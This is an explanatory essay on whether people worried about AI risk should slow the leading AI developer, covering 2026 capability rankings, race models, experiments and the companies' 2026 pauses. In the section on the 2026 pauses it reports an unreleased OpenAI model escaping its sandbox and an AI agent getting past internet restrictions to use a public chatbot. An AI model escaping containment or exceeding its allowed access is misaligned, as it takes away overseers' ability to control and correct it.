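# Should people concerned with AI safety weaken the leading AI developer when its caution is uncertain?

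## What would it mean to weaken the leading AI developer?

A few companies train the most capable AI systems. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States. Their competitors include Meta, xAI and several Chinese firms, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Many people who build these systems think the work could end in catastrophe, by which they usually mean that humans lose control of AI more capable than they are. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend), puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

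Anyone who takes that danger seriously has a reason to slow down the leading company, because it will probably be the first to build whatever turns out to be dangerous. But it may also have the most time to stop and check its work. Which matters more depends a good deal on how careful the company is, and outsiders cannot observe that directly.

### The terms

The *leader* is the developer with the most capable AI systems at a given time, including unreleased systems that outsiders know about. The *runner-up* is the developer in second place. The *lead* is the number of months the runner-up would need to match the leader's current systems. A *change of leader* happens when the runner-up overtakes the leader.

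*Caution* is how much speed or profit a developer will give up to lower the chance of catastrophe. It describes conduct, so a chief executive can sincerely fear AI and still run a company with little caution if that fear never delays a product or costs any money. A cautious leading developer can *spend the lead*, which means using its time advantage to do safety work or to pause.

Mathematical models of AI races use three more terms. *Enmity* is how bad a developer thinks a rival's safe victory would be, from 0 (no loss) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). *Hazard* is the rate at which catastrophe occurs per unit of time, given that it has not yet occurred. A steady hazard of 1% a month gives about an 11% chance of catastrophe over a year. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for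 safety slowdown* describes one in which all developers keep racing because any that slows alone risks defeat, even though every developer might be safer if all slowed down.

### Four acts that look alike

*Weakening the leader* means any act by others that slows the leader more than it slows its rivals. People often confuse it with the leader slowing itself down, all developers slowing down, or someone helping a rival. To distinguish these cases, suppose the leader is 12 months from a dangerous level of capability and the runner-up is 15 months from it. For simplicity, assume that neither learns from the other.

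| Act | Leader arrives | Runner-up arrives | Lead afterwards | Delay before anyone arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | month 12 | month 15 | 3 months | none |
| Outsiders slow the leader by 2 months | month 14 | month 15 | 1 month | 2 months |
| Outsiders slow the leader by 5 months | month 17 | month 15 | runner-up ahead by 2 | 3 months |
| The leader slows itself by 2 months | month 14 | month 15 | 1 month | 2 months |
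| All developers slow by 2 months | month 14 | month 17 | 3 months | 2 months |
| Someone helps the runner-up by 2 months | month 12 | month 13 | 1 month | none |

A leader practises *unilateral restraint* when it slows itself while its rivals remain free to choose their speed. Outsiders could impose an equal delay, but then the leader wouldn't choose the timing. A leader that pauses by choice can move its researchers to safety work. One that has lost a lawsuit or a supply of chips might do the same, or might cut safety work first to make up the time.

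A *common rule* is a limit on speed or risk that binds every developer at the frontier. Most of the 2026 calls for a slowdown ask for something of this kind. In principle, a common rule delays every developer without changing their order, but in practice it can still weaken the leader. If only one developer has reached a capability ceiling, the ceiling slows only that developer. Because weakening is defined by its effect, such a ceiling counts as weakening the leader, whatever its drafters intended.

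Helping a rival shrinks the lead without gaining any time. In practice, an action often both slows the leader and helps a rival, as when an engineer leaves the leader for the runner-up.

### Who leads in December 2026

On public evidence, Anthropic leads, probably by less than half a year. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. In November, *The Epoch Brief* reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026). Less than three weeks earlier, it had put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which shared first place (Mantell and Stewart 2026).

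Google's public models are about four to seven months behind, depending on how fast the best score is rising. Epoch AI finds that it has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, Google's deficit of 8 points comes to about seven months. But when Epoch AI compared the best closed models of early 2026 with the best open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), an average gap of 8 points corresponded to only four months. That implies the best score was rising by about 24 points a year.

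OpenAI is closer. Lee placed GPT-6 Astra two points above Fable 5.1 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. If that margin held on the October scale, Fable 5.2 is about six points, or three to five months, ahead of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked second on its Intelligence Index on 17 November. The gap is probably smaller now, and may be a matter of weeks.

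Public leads also tend to be short. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after March 2023, and that the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5 about five points above any other company's best model. By September, it had Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 on a revised version of the index.

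None of these figures is precise. Lee gives Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while Mantell and Stewart give it 166, a difference of nearly two months of progress at the long-run rate. Epoch AI has also changed how it computes the index (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), so scores from different dates may not be comparable. The uncertainty ranges are also wide. In Epoch AI's data to June, Fable 5 scored 161 with a range of 158 to 169, which spans about nine months of progress.

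The ranking also depends on the skill tested. Lee found GPT-6 Astra ahead in mathematics, with a record 170, but behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering, by 164 to 167. Human judges produce a different ranking again. Stanford HAI (2026), Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reported ratings from March based on people's votes between competing models' answers. Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. By the usual chess formula, the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that voters prefer Anthropic's model about 53% of the time. xAI came second in that vote, yet a month later its Grok 4.3 Beta scored 149 on Epoch AI's index, below Alibaba's best model.

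Chinese developers are further back. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a low estimate from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. The newest estimate is higher. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in late November that the gap may reach nine months. Chips probably contribute to the gap. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. For the near future, then, another American company would almost certainly be the one to take over first place from Anthropic.

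### What the rankings leave out

These scores cover only models that outsiders can test, and the leading companies have better ones. Sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) say that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. What the public has learned about these models does not settle which company is ahead. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI had already announced that one of its own unreleased models had solved a Millennium Prize problem, as Axios reported.

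A company can hold a model back for months, or release it to only a few users. Anthropic disclosed its Claude Mythos model on 7 April 2026, and the general public first got a model of that class, Fable 5, on 9 June. The company still sells one underlying model under two names. Fable has extra safeguards and is open to all, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) calls Mythos 5.2 the most powerful model in the world, which may be right among models that have been announced and put on sale. Mills also describes a debate inside both companies about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. If they do, outsiders will learn less and less about the lead from public rankings.

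Internal models also matter because developers use them to build the next ones. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week study of this at Anthropic, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, carried out between August and October 2026. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. If a leader moved twice as fast as its runner-up, the runner-up would need six months to make the progress the leader made in three, so the length of the lead in months would depend on which company's pace was used to measure it.

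METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the most informative evidence METR saw, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company that wants to keep its lead has good reason to hide how large the lead is. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that outside testing is also getting harder, at least for the skills that matter to AI research. So although Anthropic leads among released models, the leader could be either Anthropic or OpenAI when unreleased models are included.

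### Who might do the weakening

The *safety-minded actors* in this debate are people and institutions whose main aim is to avoid an AI catastrophe. Employees can refuse work, resign or speak out. Funders can move money, and campaigners can turn customers and voters against a company. Regulators can investigate and restrict. A rival developer may also count if it sincerely believes it is more careful than the leader.

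People concerned with AI safety disagree even when they have the same fears and much of the same information. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic because he thought neither it nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger and conceded that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but said he believed the company was trying its best. The two differ mainly over what a worried person should do about a company like Anthropic.

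People also disagree about who would benefit from a slowdown. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, rejects a pause, arguing that China would not join it, and some people who put safety first share that worry. Others expect a visible blow to the leader to change what governments are willing to do, an effect that can't be measured in months. Financial interests complicate these disagreements. A rival gains customers when the leader is weakened, whatever the rival's motives, and employees who criticise their company may own shares in it. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has pointed to technology companies' long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

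### The four unknowns

Much of the quarrel comes down to four quantities that nobody knows well.

How much the world loses when the leader falls behind depends partly on how cautious the leader is. The world loses little if the leader would never give up a week of progress for safety, but it may lose a good deal if the leader would stop for months at the right moment.

The runner-up's caution matters as much as the leader's, because the runner-up would take over if the leader fell behind. Proof that the leader is reckless is not enough to justify weakening it if the runner-up is at least as reckless. At present, this means comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, whichever of them has the better internal models, and perhaps with Google.

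Weakening the leader could also put another developer in front. In the invented example, the leader stayed in front after losing two months but not after losing five. If the true lead could be anywhere from a few weeks to five months, an outsider who sets the leader back by two months cannot know whether it will stay in front.

The last is the time gained, meaning how much later the dangerous capability arrives anywhere. When the developers work independently, the time gained can't exceed the lead. Slowing the leader by five months delayed the capability by only three, because the runner-up reached it on its original schedule. But real developers learn from each other. If the runner-up has been copying the leader's methods, slowing the leader slows both, and the gain can exceed the lead. If the leader's staff and customers move to the runner-up instead, the gain can shrink towards zero.

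These quantities also affect one another. The leader's caution may depend on the size of its lead, so shortening the lead could change the conduct that outsiders were trying to judge.

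## Does a lead make its holder more careful?

People who want to avoid weakening a careful leader usually think of its lead as time it can use for safety research. In the earlier example, the leader is 12 months from a dangerous level of capability and the runner-up is 15 months away. At month 12 the leader can stop just short of that level and spend three months studying a system that nobody else has. Its researchers can test whether their control methods work on that system, which they can't learn from weaker systems that lack the relevant abilities.

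Suppose that outsiders delay the leader by two months at the start. It now reaches the brink at month 14 and can wait only one month before the runner-up arrives. If the leader was certain to spend its whole lead waiting at the brink, the first crossing comes at month 15 with or without the delay, so the outsiders have gained no time. They have only swapped two months at the brink for two months earlier on, when the system most worth studying doesn't exist yet. If the leader was never going to stop, the delay postpones the first crossing from month 12 to month 14.

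The argument also applies to voluntary pauses. A careful leader that pauses early and alone may lose its lead to a less careful developer, which would then build the dangerous system. Some supporters of this view even oppose an early slowdown by all the leading developers together, because it would use up their lead over developers outside the agreement.

There are good reasons to doubt that a leader can save its lead for the most dangerous stage. Nobody knows when that stage begins, so a leader can always say that it hasn't come yet. Recent leads have been short, so today's will probably be gone by then unless that stage is very near. Stopping early may also have political effects, since a company that gives up money because of a danger may persuade people who ignore warnings from a company that is still selling its AI.

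Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can also pull its competitors towards better safety practices, because job candidates and customers reward the company that has them. He concedes that this works from second place too, though less powerfully, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Influence over competitors is therefore a weaker reason to protect a lead than the time a lead gives its holder.

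But the argument from time assumes that a developer with a longer lead will give more of it to safety.

### Safety as the lead divided by enmity

The best-known mathematical support for that assumption is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward its rivals.

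Suppose there are two teams, and each knows the other's capability. The leader picks safety *s*. To overtake it, the runner-up has to make up the whole lead by taking more risk, so its own safety must fall below *s* − lead. Undercutting is therefore worth just under *s* − lead to the runner-up. If it stands aside, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the runner-up. Undercutting pays only if

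*s* − lead > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > lead / *e*.

The leader can therefore raise its safety as far as lead / *e*, where *e* is the runner-up's enmity, without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it. The formula uses the runner-up's enmity because the runner-up decides whether to undercut. Once the lead is as large as that enmity, the leader can choose complete safety.

With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. To win, the runner-up would have to set its own safety level below 0.1, which would be worth slightly less than 0.1 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, so the runner-up does slightly better by not competing. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, winning would be worth almost 0.2 to the runner-up and letting the leader win only 0.12, so the runner-up would cut its precautions and win.

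Armstrong and colleagues don't consider attacks on the leader, but their rule implies what would happen if outsiders reduced the leader's capability and both teams then chose again.

| Cut to the leader's capability | Who is ahead | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | the original leader, by 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | the original leader, by 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.4 | neither | 0 | 100% |
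| 0.8 | the former runner-up, by 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |

When two teams are tied, either can win by being slightly less careful than the other, so both keep cutting precautions until neither takes any. A blow to the leader large enough to put its rival ahead returns the risk to its original level, because the teams differ only in capability. By this reasoning, an outsider does the most harm by bringing the leader level with its rival.

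The 50% is a best case, because with these numbers any safety level between 0.4 and 0.5 is stable for the leader, provided the runner-up's is 0.4 lower. So a leader at 0.5 has a rival at 0.1 close behind it. If the leader suddenly dropped out and the rival won before it could change its plans, the chance of disaster would be 90%.

Enmity matters as much as the lead. If the runner-up's enmity fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the original lead would be enough for complete safety. If it rose to 1, the chance of disaster would increase from 50% to 60%. We can also infer from the formula that a campaign persuading the runner-up's staff that it would be terrible if the leader won could raise the risk without slowing the leader.

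Adding competitors usually narrows the leader's lead. In a model where each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 0.8, and enmity is 0.8, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. With two teams, the risk falls to 50% if neither knows its own capability or its rival's, because neither knows that the other is close.

This model leaves out much of the real question. Nothing in it takes time, so weakening the leader can't delay anything, and delay is the main benefit people hope for. A leader also can't use its time to learn how to make AI safer, and precautions only slow it down. Only the winner's precautions matter, so a runner-up's accident never hurts anyone. All the teams have the same enmity, fear disaster equally and know exactly how much risk each shortcut adds, so the model can't represent developers with unequal caution. Armstrong and colleagues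 suggest adding differing enmities, uncertainty and a race that unfolds over time. The model does support the narrower point that pressure from a close rival can make a developer cut corners even if it fears disaster as much as anyone.

### A leader that stops and waits

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) do include time in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They wrote it in response to Amodei's call in September for AI companies to slow down, and they ask when companies that care only about profit would do so without government help.

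In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to increase their capability, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents factors such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed, *g*, which is slower than racing. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the hazard rises or stays the same as that firm moves further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a lower rate, β, as its rival's capability rises.

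Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns. In the first, both firms race forever. In the second, which they call pacing, the follower races while the leader advances to a chosen distance above the safety threshold and then stops. It waits until either the threshold or the follower catches up. Once both firms are on the threshold, they advance together as fast as it rises. This is close to what people mean by spending a lead, except that stopping doesn't speed up safety research.

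Which pattern can last depends on the effective hazard, a number that measures how much disaster risk reduces the value of racing from the threshold.

| Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium | Range if α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | racing, but not lasting joint pacing | below 0.5 |
| between the two cutoffs | racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| above (1 − *g*)α | pacing, but not racing | above 1 |

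The lower cutoff reflects the profit growth a firm gives up when both firms pace instead of racing. The upper cutoff is higher because a firm gives up more when it slows down while its rival races. Above the upper cutoff, a leader does better by pausing for a while even if its rival never stops.

In the middle range, the leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a leader that is on the threshold, 0.1 units of capability ahead. Racing at once is worth 0.345 to the leader, relative to its starting profit. Slowing down is worth 0.340 if the rival catches up and keeps racing, but their formulas give about 0.370 if the rival catches up and then paces. So with the same lead and the same fear of disaster, the leader would race if it expected the rival to keep racing and slow down if it expected the rival to pace.

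A longer lead can make waiting less attractive, because a leader that waits for its rival loses more when the rival has further to come. In the example, pacing at once beats racing forever only if the gap is below about 0.29. Fudenberg and Koh don't discuss weakening a leader, but one could infer that a modest setback would sometimes make it more willing to stop, and a smaller gap is also safer in other models. The setback would also reduce how far the frontier is above the threshold for as long as the leader stayed in front. If it put the rival ahead, the rival would face the incentives the leader faced before.

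A lead doesn't make its holder more careful if safety is too far behind, because waiting for it to catch up would take so long, and be so dangerous in itself, that the leader does better to keep racing. Faster safety progress and greater patience make pacing easier to sustain. Any concern for the rest of humanity would also help, since the firms in the model count only their own lost profits.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh model this by adding a delay between building a system and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the system. A firm can use the delay to race in secret, and by the time its rival responds, the firm has a lasting advantage. When the hazard is in the middle range and can't rise above the upper cutoff, pacing is possible only if the delay is short enough. At low hazard no delay is short enough, and at high hazard pacing is possible with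 any delay.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that teams are safer when they know less about each other. But the teams in their model choose only once, while firms that keep watching each other can respond to a rival's restraint with their own, provided they can see it. The present situation, in which Anthropic and OpenAI both hold unreleased models, is closer to that of firms watching each other. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies to shorten the delay before each firm sees what the other is doing, and Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun to work with some.

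### What people do when they are ahead

Both models describe ideally rational players. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how 338 people behaved in a simple race. Participants played in pairs and each round chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a one in five chance of being the last.

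The player in front at the end won a prize, but could lose everything to a setback. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development. For a player who had chosen it in every round, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who finished behind never faced the setback.

The researchers' main preregistered predictions failed. People whose maximum risk was 90% chose unsafe development about as often as people whose maximum was 60%. A separate test of each person's willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either.

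In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices from the second round onwards, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice when both players had just chosen safe development. The evidence for this is weak. The *p*-value is 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05, in a model that accounts for the player's first choice, and 0.113 in a model that doesn't. The paper's title suggests much stronger evidence. The opponent's previous choice was a much better predictor, since an unsafe choice by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80%.

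The effect of a lead also depended on the player's previous choice. The interaction term, which measures how much the effect of race position changes when that choice was unsafe, was positive (0.466, *p* = 0.011) and larger in magnitude than the main effect of being ahead (−0.296). For a player who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe opponent, the two sum to 0.170, so a longer lead went with slightly more unsafe choices. Perhaps a lead relaxes people who are already careful and encourages those who got it by taking risks. Winners chose unsafe development more often than losers, as one would expect in a game where taking risks speeds up development.

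We can't be confident that this result applies to companies. The participants risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm a careful rival. They had no shareholders or safety staff, and they couldn't use a lead to make the next step safer.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) repeated the race with seven language models as players. The models differed in how they responded to being ahead or behind, and some choices changed when the researchers presented the same rules differently. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the score, so their play is poor evidence about how anyone responds to a lead.

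### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both recently given up time for safety, in quite different circumstances.

OpenAI has slowed its AI development twice. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that in August the company paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason, early evidence that its coming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. In September, an AI agent got past internet restrictions during a training run and used a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, along with any use of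 them that involved tools. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, this pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, and frontier training now runs without live internet access.

Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reported Altman as saying that the shift towards safety would have a cost but be worth it. OpenAI later said its pause carried a competitive cost, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The company may also have had other motives for pausing. Nine days before the September pause, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company with that shortage loses less by stopping a training run, though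 the shortage can't explain why the pause followed a security failure.

OpenAI's pause probably wasn't a case of a developer using its lead to be careful. OpenAI was roughly level with Anthropic on public rankings in September, and it paused because something had gone wrong. It lost 11 days. The pause still counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which a developer with no lead can't take any precautions.

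Anthropic has a better claim to have acted carefully. On 30 November, Amodei announced in an essay that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The delay runs from November to January, according to a passage of the essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The company wanted time to protect its model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident forced the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones.

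Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which seems fair. If Anthropic's public lead in November was three months, the delay could use up nearly half of it, and if the lead was a matter of weeks, all of it. The actual loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models and doing other research while pretraining is delayed.

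One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would prompt a whistleblower to come forward. A third pointed out that OpenAI's safety problems had delayed it by about as long that autumn. If so, Anthropic may have matched OpenAI's delay and kept most of its lead.

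Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the company sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice. The November delay is still the clearest public case of a leader giving up time before an accident. We can't tell from one case whether Anthropic would have waited longer with a longer lead, or not at all with a shorter one.

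### What would show that a leader would not stop

A leader that has never paused may be saving its lead for a more dangerous stage, as it should according to the argument from time. An indifferent leader would look the same to outsiders. They can tell the two apart only if the developer says in advance what would make it stop, and that condition arises while it is still ahead, so that they can see whether it stops.

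Anthropic has partly done this. Amodei says the company decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. If Anthropic begins pretraining in January without meeting that standard, that would be strong evidence that it won't give up some of its lead for safety when the sacrifice is large. If it delays further while OpenAI trains at full speed, that would be good evidence that it will. To judge either case, somebody outside the company's management has to know what the standard is, and an evaluator with an employee's access could find out.

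Records of computing use would help settle the commenter's doubt. If the chips set aside for pretraining were used to make existing models more capable, Anthropic gave up little by delaying, and the delay added little safety. The same records could show whether the company keeps to its 14-day wait when a new model looks especially useful for research.

Testing whether a lead makes a developer more careful would require observing the same developer with leads of different sizes. If Anthropic's lead grew from one month to four and its safety delays stayed at six weeks, it would be using the extra time to stay ahead. An outsider who shortened that lead would then prevent less safety work than the argument from time suggests.

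## When would slowing the leader lower the danger?

The leader has the most capable AI, which is probably also the most dangerous, so slowing the leader should delay the danger for everyone. This is a reason to weaken the leader even if it is no worse than its rivals.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms and assumes that the hazard depends only on the more advanced firm's technology, so a runner-up adds no danger while it stays behind. The danger comes from developing the technology and disappears once both firms have stopped. But in Fudenberg and Koh's later model of pacing, a system above the safety threshold stays dangerous even during a pause. In both models, one firm's halt doesn't end the danger if the other keeps going.

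The danger may also grow steeply. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) assumes that it grows exponentially with capability, so that three quarters of the total hazard falls in the second half of the path. At full speed, the hazard rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month. Over a month at a constant rate, the chance of catastrophe would be about 0.5% at the starting rate and 70% at the final one. The paper also assumes that a month of safety work removes 8.3% of the hazard still to come. An early month of delay would therefore add little risk and give researchers time to reduce the much larger risk ahead. All these figures are assumptions, but they show why someone might prefer slowing the leader now to trusting it to stop later.

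Slowing the leader lowers the danger only if something else improves during the delay. If the leader passes through every dangerous level of capability two months later and nothing else has changed, the world runs the same risk at a later date.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, thinks that a good deal of slowing would lower the danger. A year's delay gives safety researchers another year to work and gives governments and the public time to change their minds. The public already seems receptive to slowing down. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a February 2026 Pew poll in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly.

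Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, compares the benefits and harms of delay in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence would prevent all these deaths and catastrophes, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks a reduction of that size would be easy to achieve for at least the first few years of delay. For a two-month delay, the equivalent reduction is between about 0.02 and 0.17 percentage points.

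But Carlsmith describes an ideal slowdown that binds every developer. When outsiders slow only the leader, the benefit ends when another developer reaches the same capabilities.

### What followers learn from the leader

The runner-up will slow down with the leader if it depends on the leader's work. When a leader publishes a method, its rivals can skip the failed experiments that led to it. Even a product announcement helps rivals, because it shows that something is possible. Engineers who change jobs bring knowledge that never appears in papers. A follower can also use distillation, which means sending the leader's model a huge number of questions and training its own model to produce similar answers.

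A slowdown would affect these channels differently. Methods that the leader has already published would keep helping its rivals for a while. A company that relies on distillation could keep improving until it came close to the leader's best public model, when it would have little left to copy. Delaying the leader's next release would then hold that company back, even if the leader's training continued on schedule. But a slowdown might help the runner-up if engineers leave the struggling leader, since they may take its methods with them.

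The effect on the time gained can be large. In the earlier example, the leader was 12 months from a dangerous capability and the runner-up 15. Suppose outsiders delay the leader by five months, and this delays the runner-up by some fraction of that time.

| Share of the delay that passes on | Leader arrives | Runner-up arrives | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | month 17 | month 15 | 3 months |
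| 20% | month 17 | month 16 | 4 months |
| 40% | month 17 | month 17 | 5 months |
| 100% | month 17 | month 20 | 5 months |

Once 40% passes on, the world gains the full five months and the runner-up doesn't overtake. However, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms may delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experiments, so if the leader stopped experimenting, some of those firms might start.

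The usual objection to slowing the leader is that a follower with its own resources will take its place. This is fairly convincing for the companies closest to Anthropic. OpenAI and Google have their own researchers and chips, and can make most of the necessary discoveries themselves. The developers who depend most on copying are probably further back, so they wouldn't be the ones to take the lead.

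Even a developer with much less computing power could eventually catch a leader that had paused. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. The estimate's range is five to 14 months, so the developer with a tenth could take from about 17 months to nearly four years. Carlsmith expects progress to slow during a widespread pause, because fewer people would be working on AI and they would have fewer chips for experiments, though AI systems that do research could speed it up again.

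Grace quotes an even bleaker forecast from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who expects five more developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. If he is right, stopping one company wouldn't prevent dangerous AI permanently, but the delay could still be worthwhile. Grace complains that people often treat a temporary delay as no delay at all.

### Would the runner-up go ahead alone?

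A runner-up that could take the leader's place might not want to. Grace illustrates this with a game in which two players each decide whether to build a dangerous AI. A player who builds loses one unit, and building has a 50% chance of destroying everything, in which case each player loses ten. If the world survives and only one player has built, that player takes ten from the other. The table gives a player's average result.

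| | The other builds | The other doesn't build |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Don't build | −10 | 0 |

Each player wants to do whatever the other does. Grace uses the game to argue that AI development may not be an arms race, in which everyone does better by building whatever the others do. The game also gives a reason to weaken a leader. If outsiders made it impossible for the leader to build, the runner-up would get −1 from building and 0 from stopping, so it would stop too.

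This depends heavily on how dangerous the runner-up thinks AI is. If the chance of destruction is *p*, a player who builds alone gets 9 − 20*p* on average, which is positive when *p* is below 45%. At 10%, close to some industry insiders' estimates, building alone is worth 7, so the runner-up would carry on without the leader. But Grace's numbers are invented, and she points out that extinction is worse than ten times the cost of the research. If each player's payoff from destruction were −100, a lone builder would stop at any risk above about 8%.

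*Racing to Ruin* offers some further support. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, stopping is permanent, and a firm whose rival has stopped continues at least as far as a monopolist would. The remaining firm's incentive to continue is weaker, or at least no stronger, if its rival stopped at a less advanced stage. Stopping a leader early could therefore remove some of the pressure on the runner-up, though the runner-up would still have its own profits as a reason to continue. The runner-up also has to see that its rival has stopped. If firms learn this slowly enough, both can keep racing until disaster, each waiting for the other to stop first. The same thing happens if each believes the other will probably never stop.

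Some developers may not believe in the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), including several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. AGI is AI that can match people across most mental tasks. Few of those projects can have been near the frontier, but a runner-up with the same attitude would act the same if the leader were gone.

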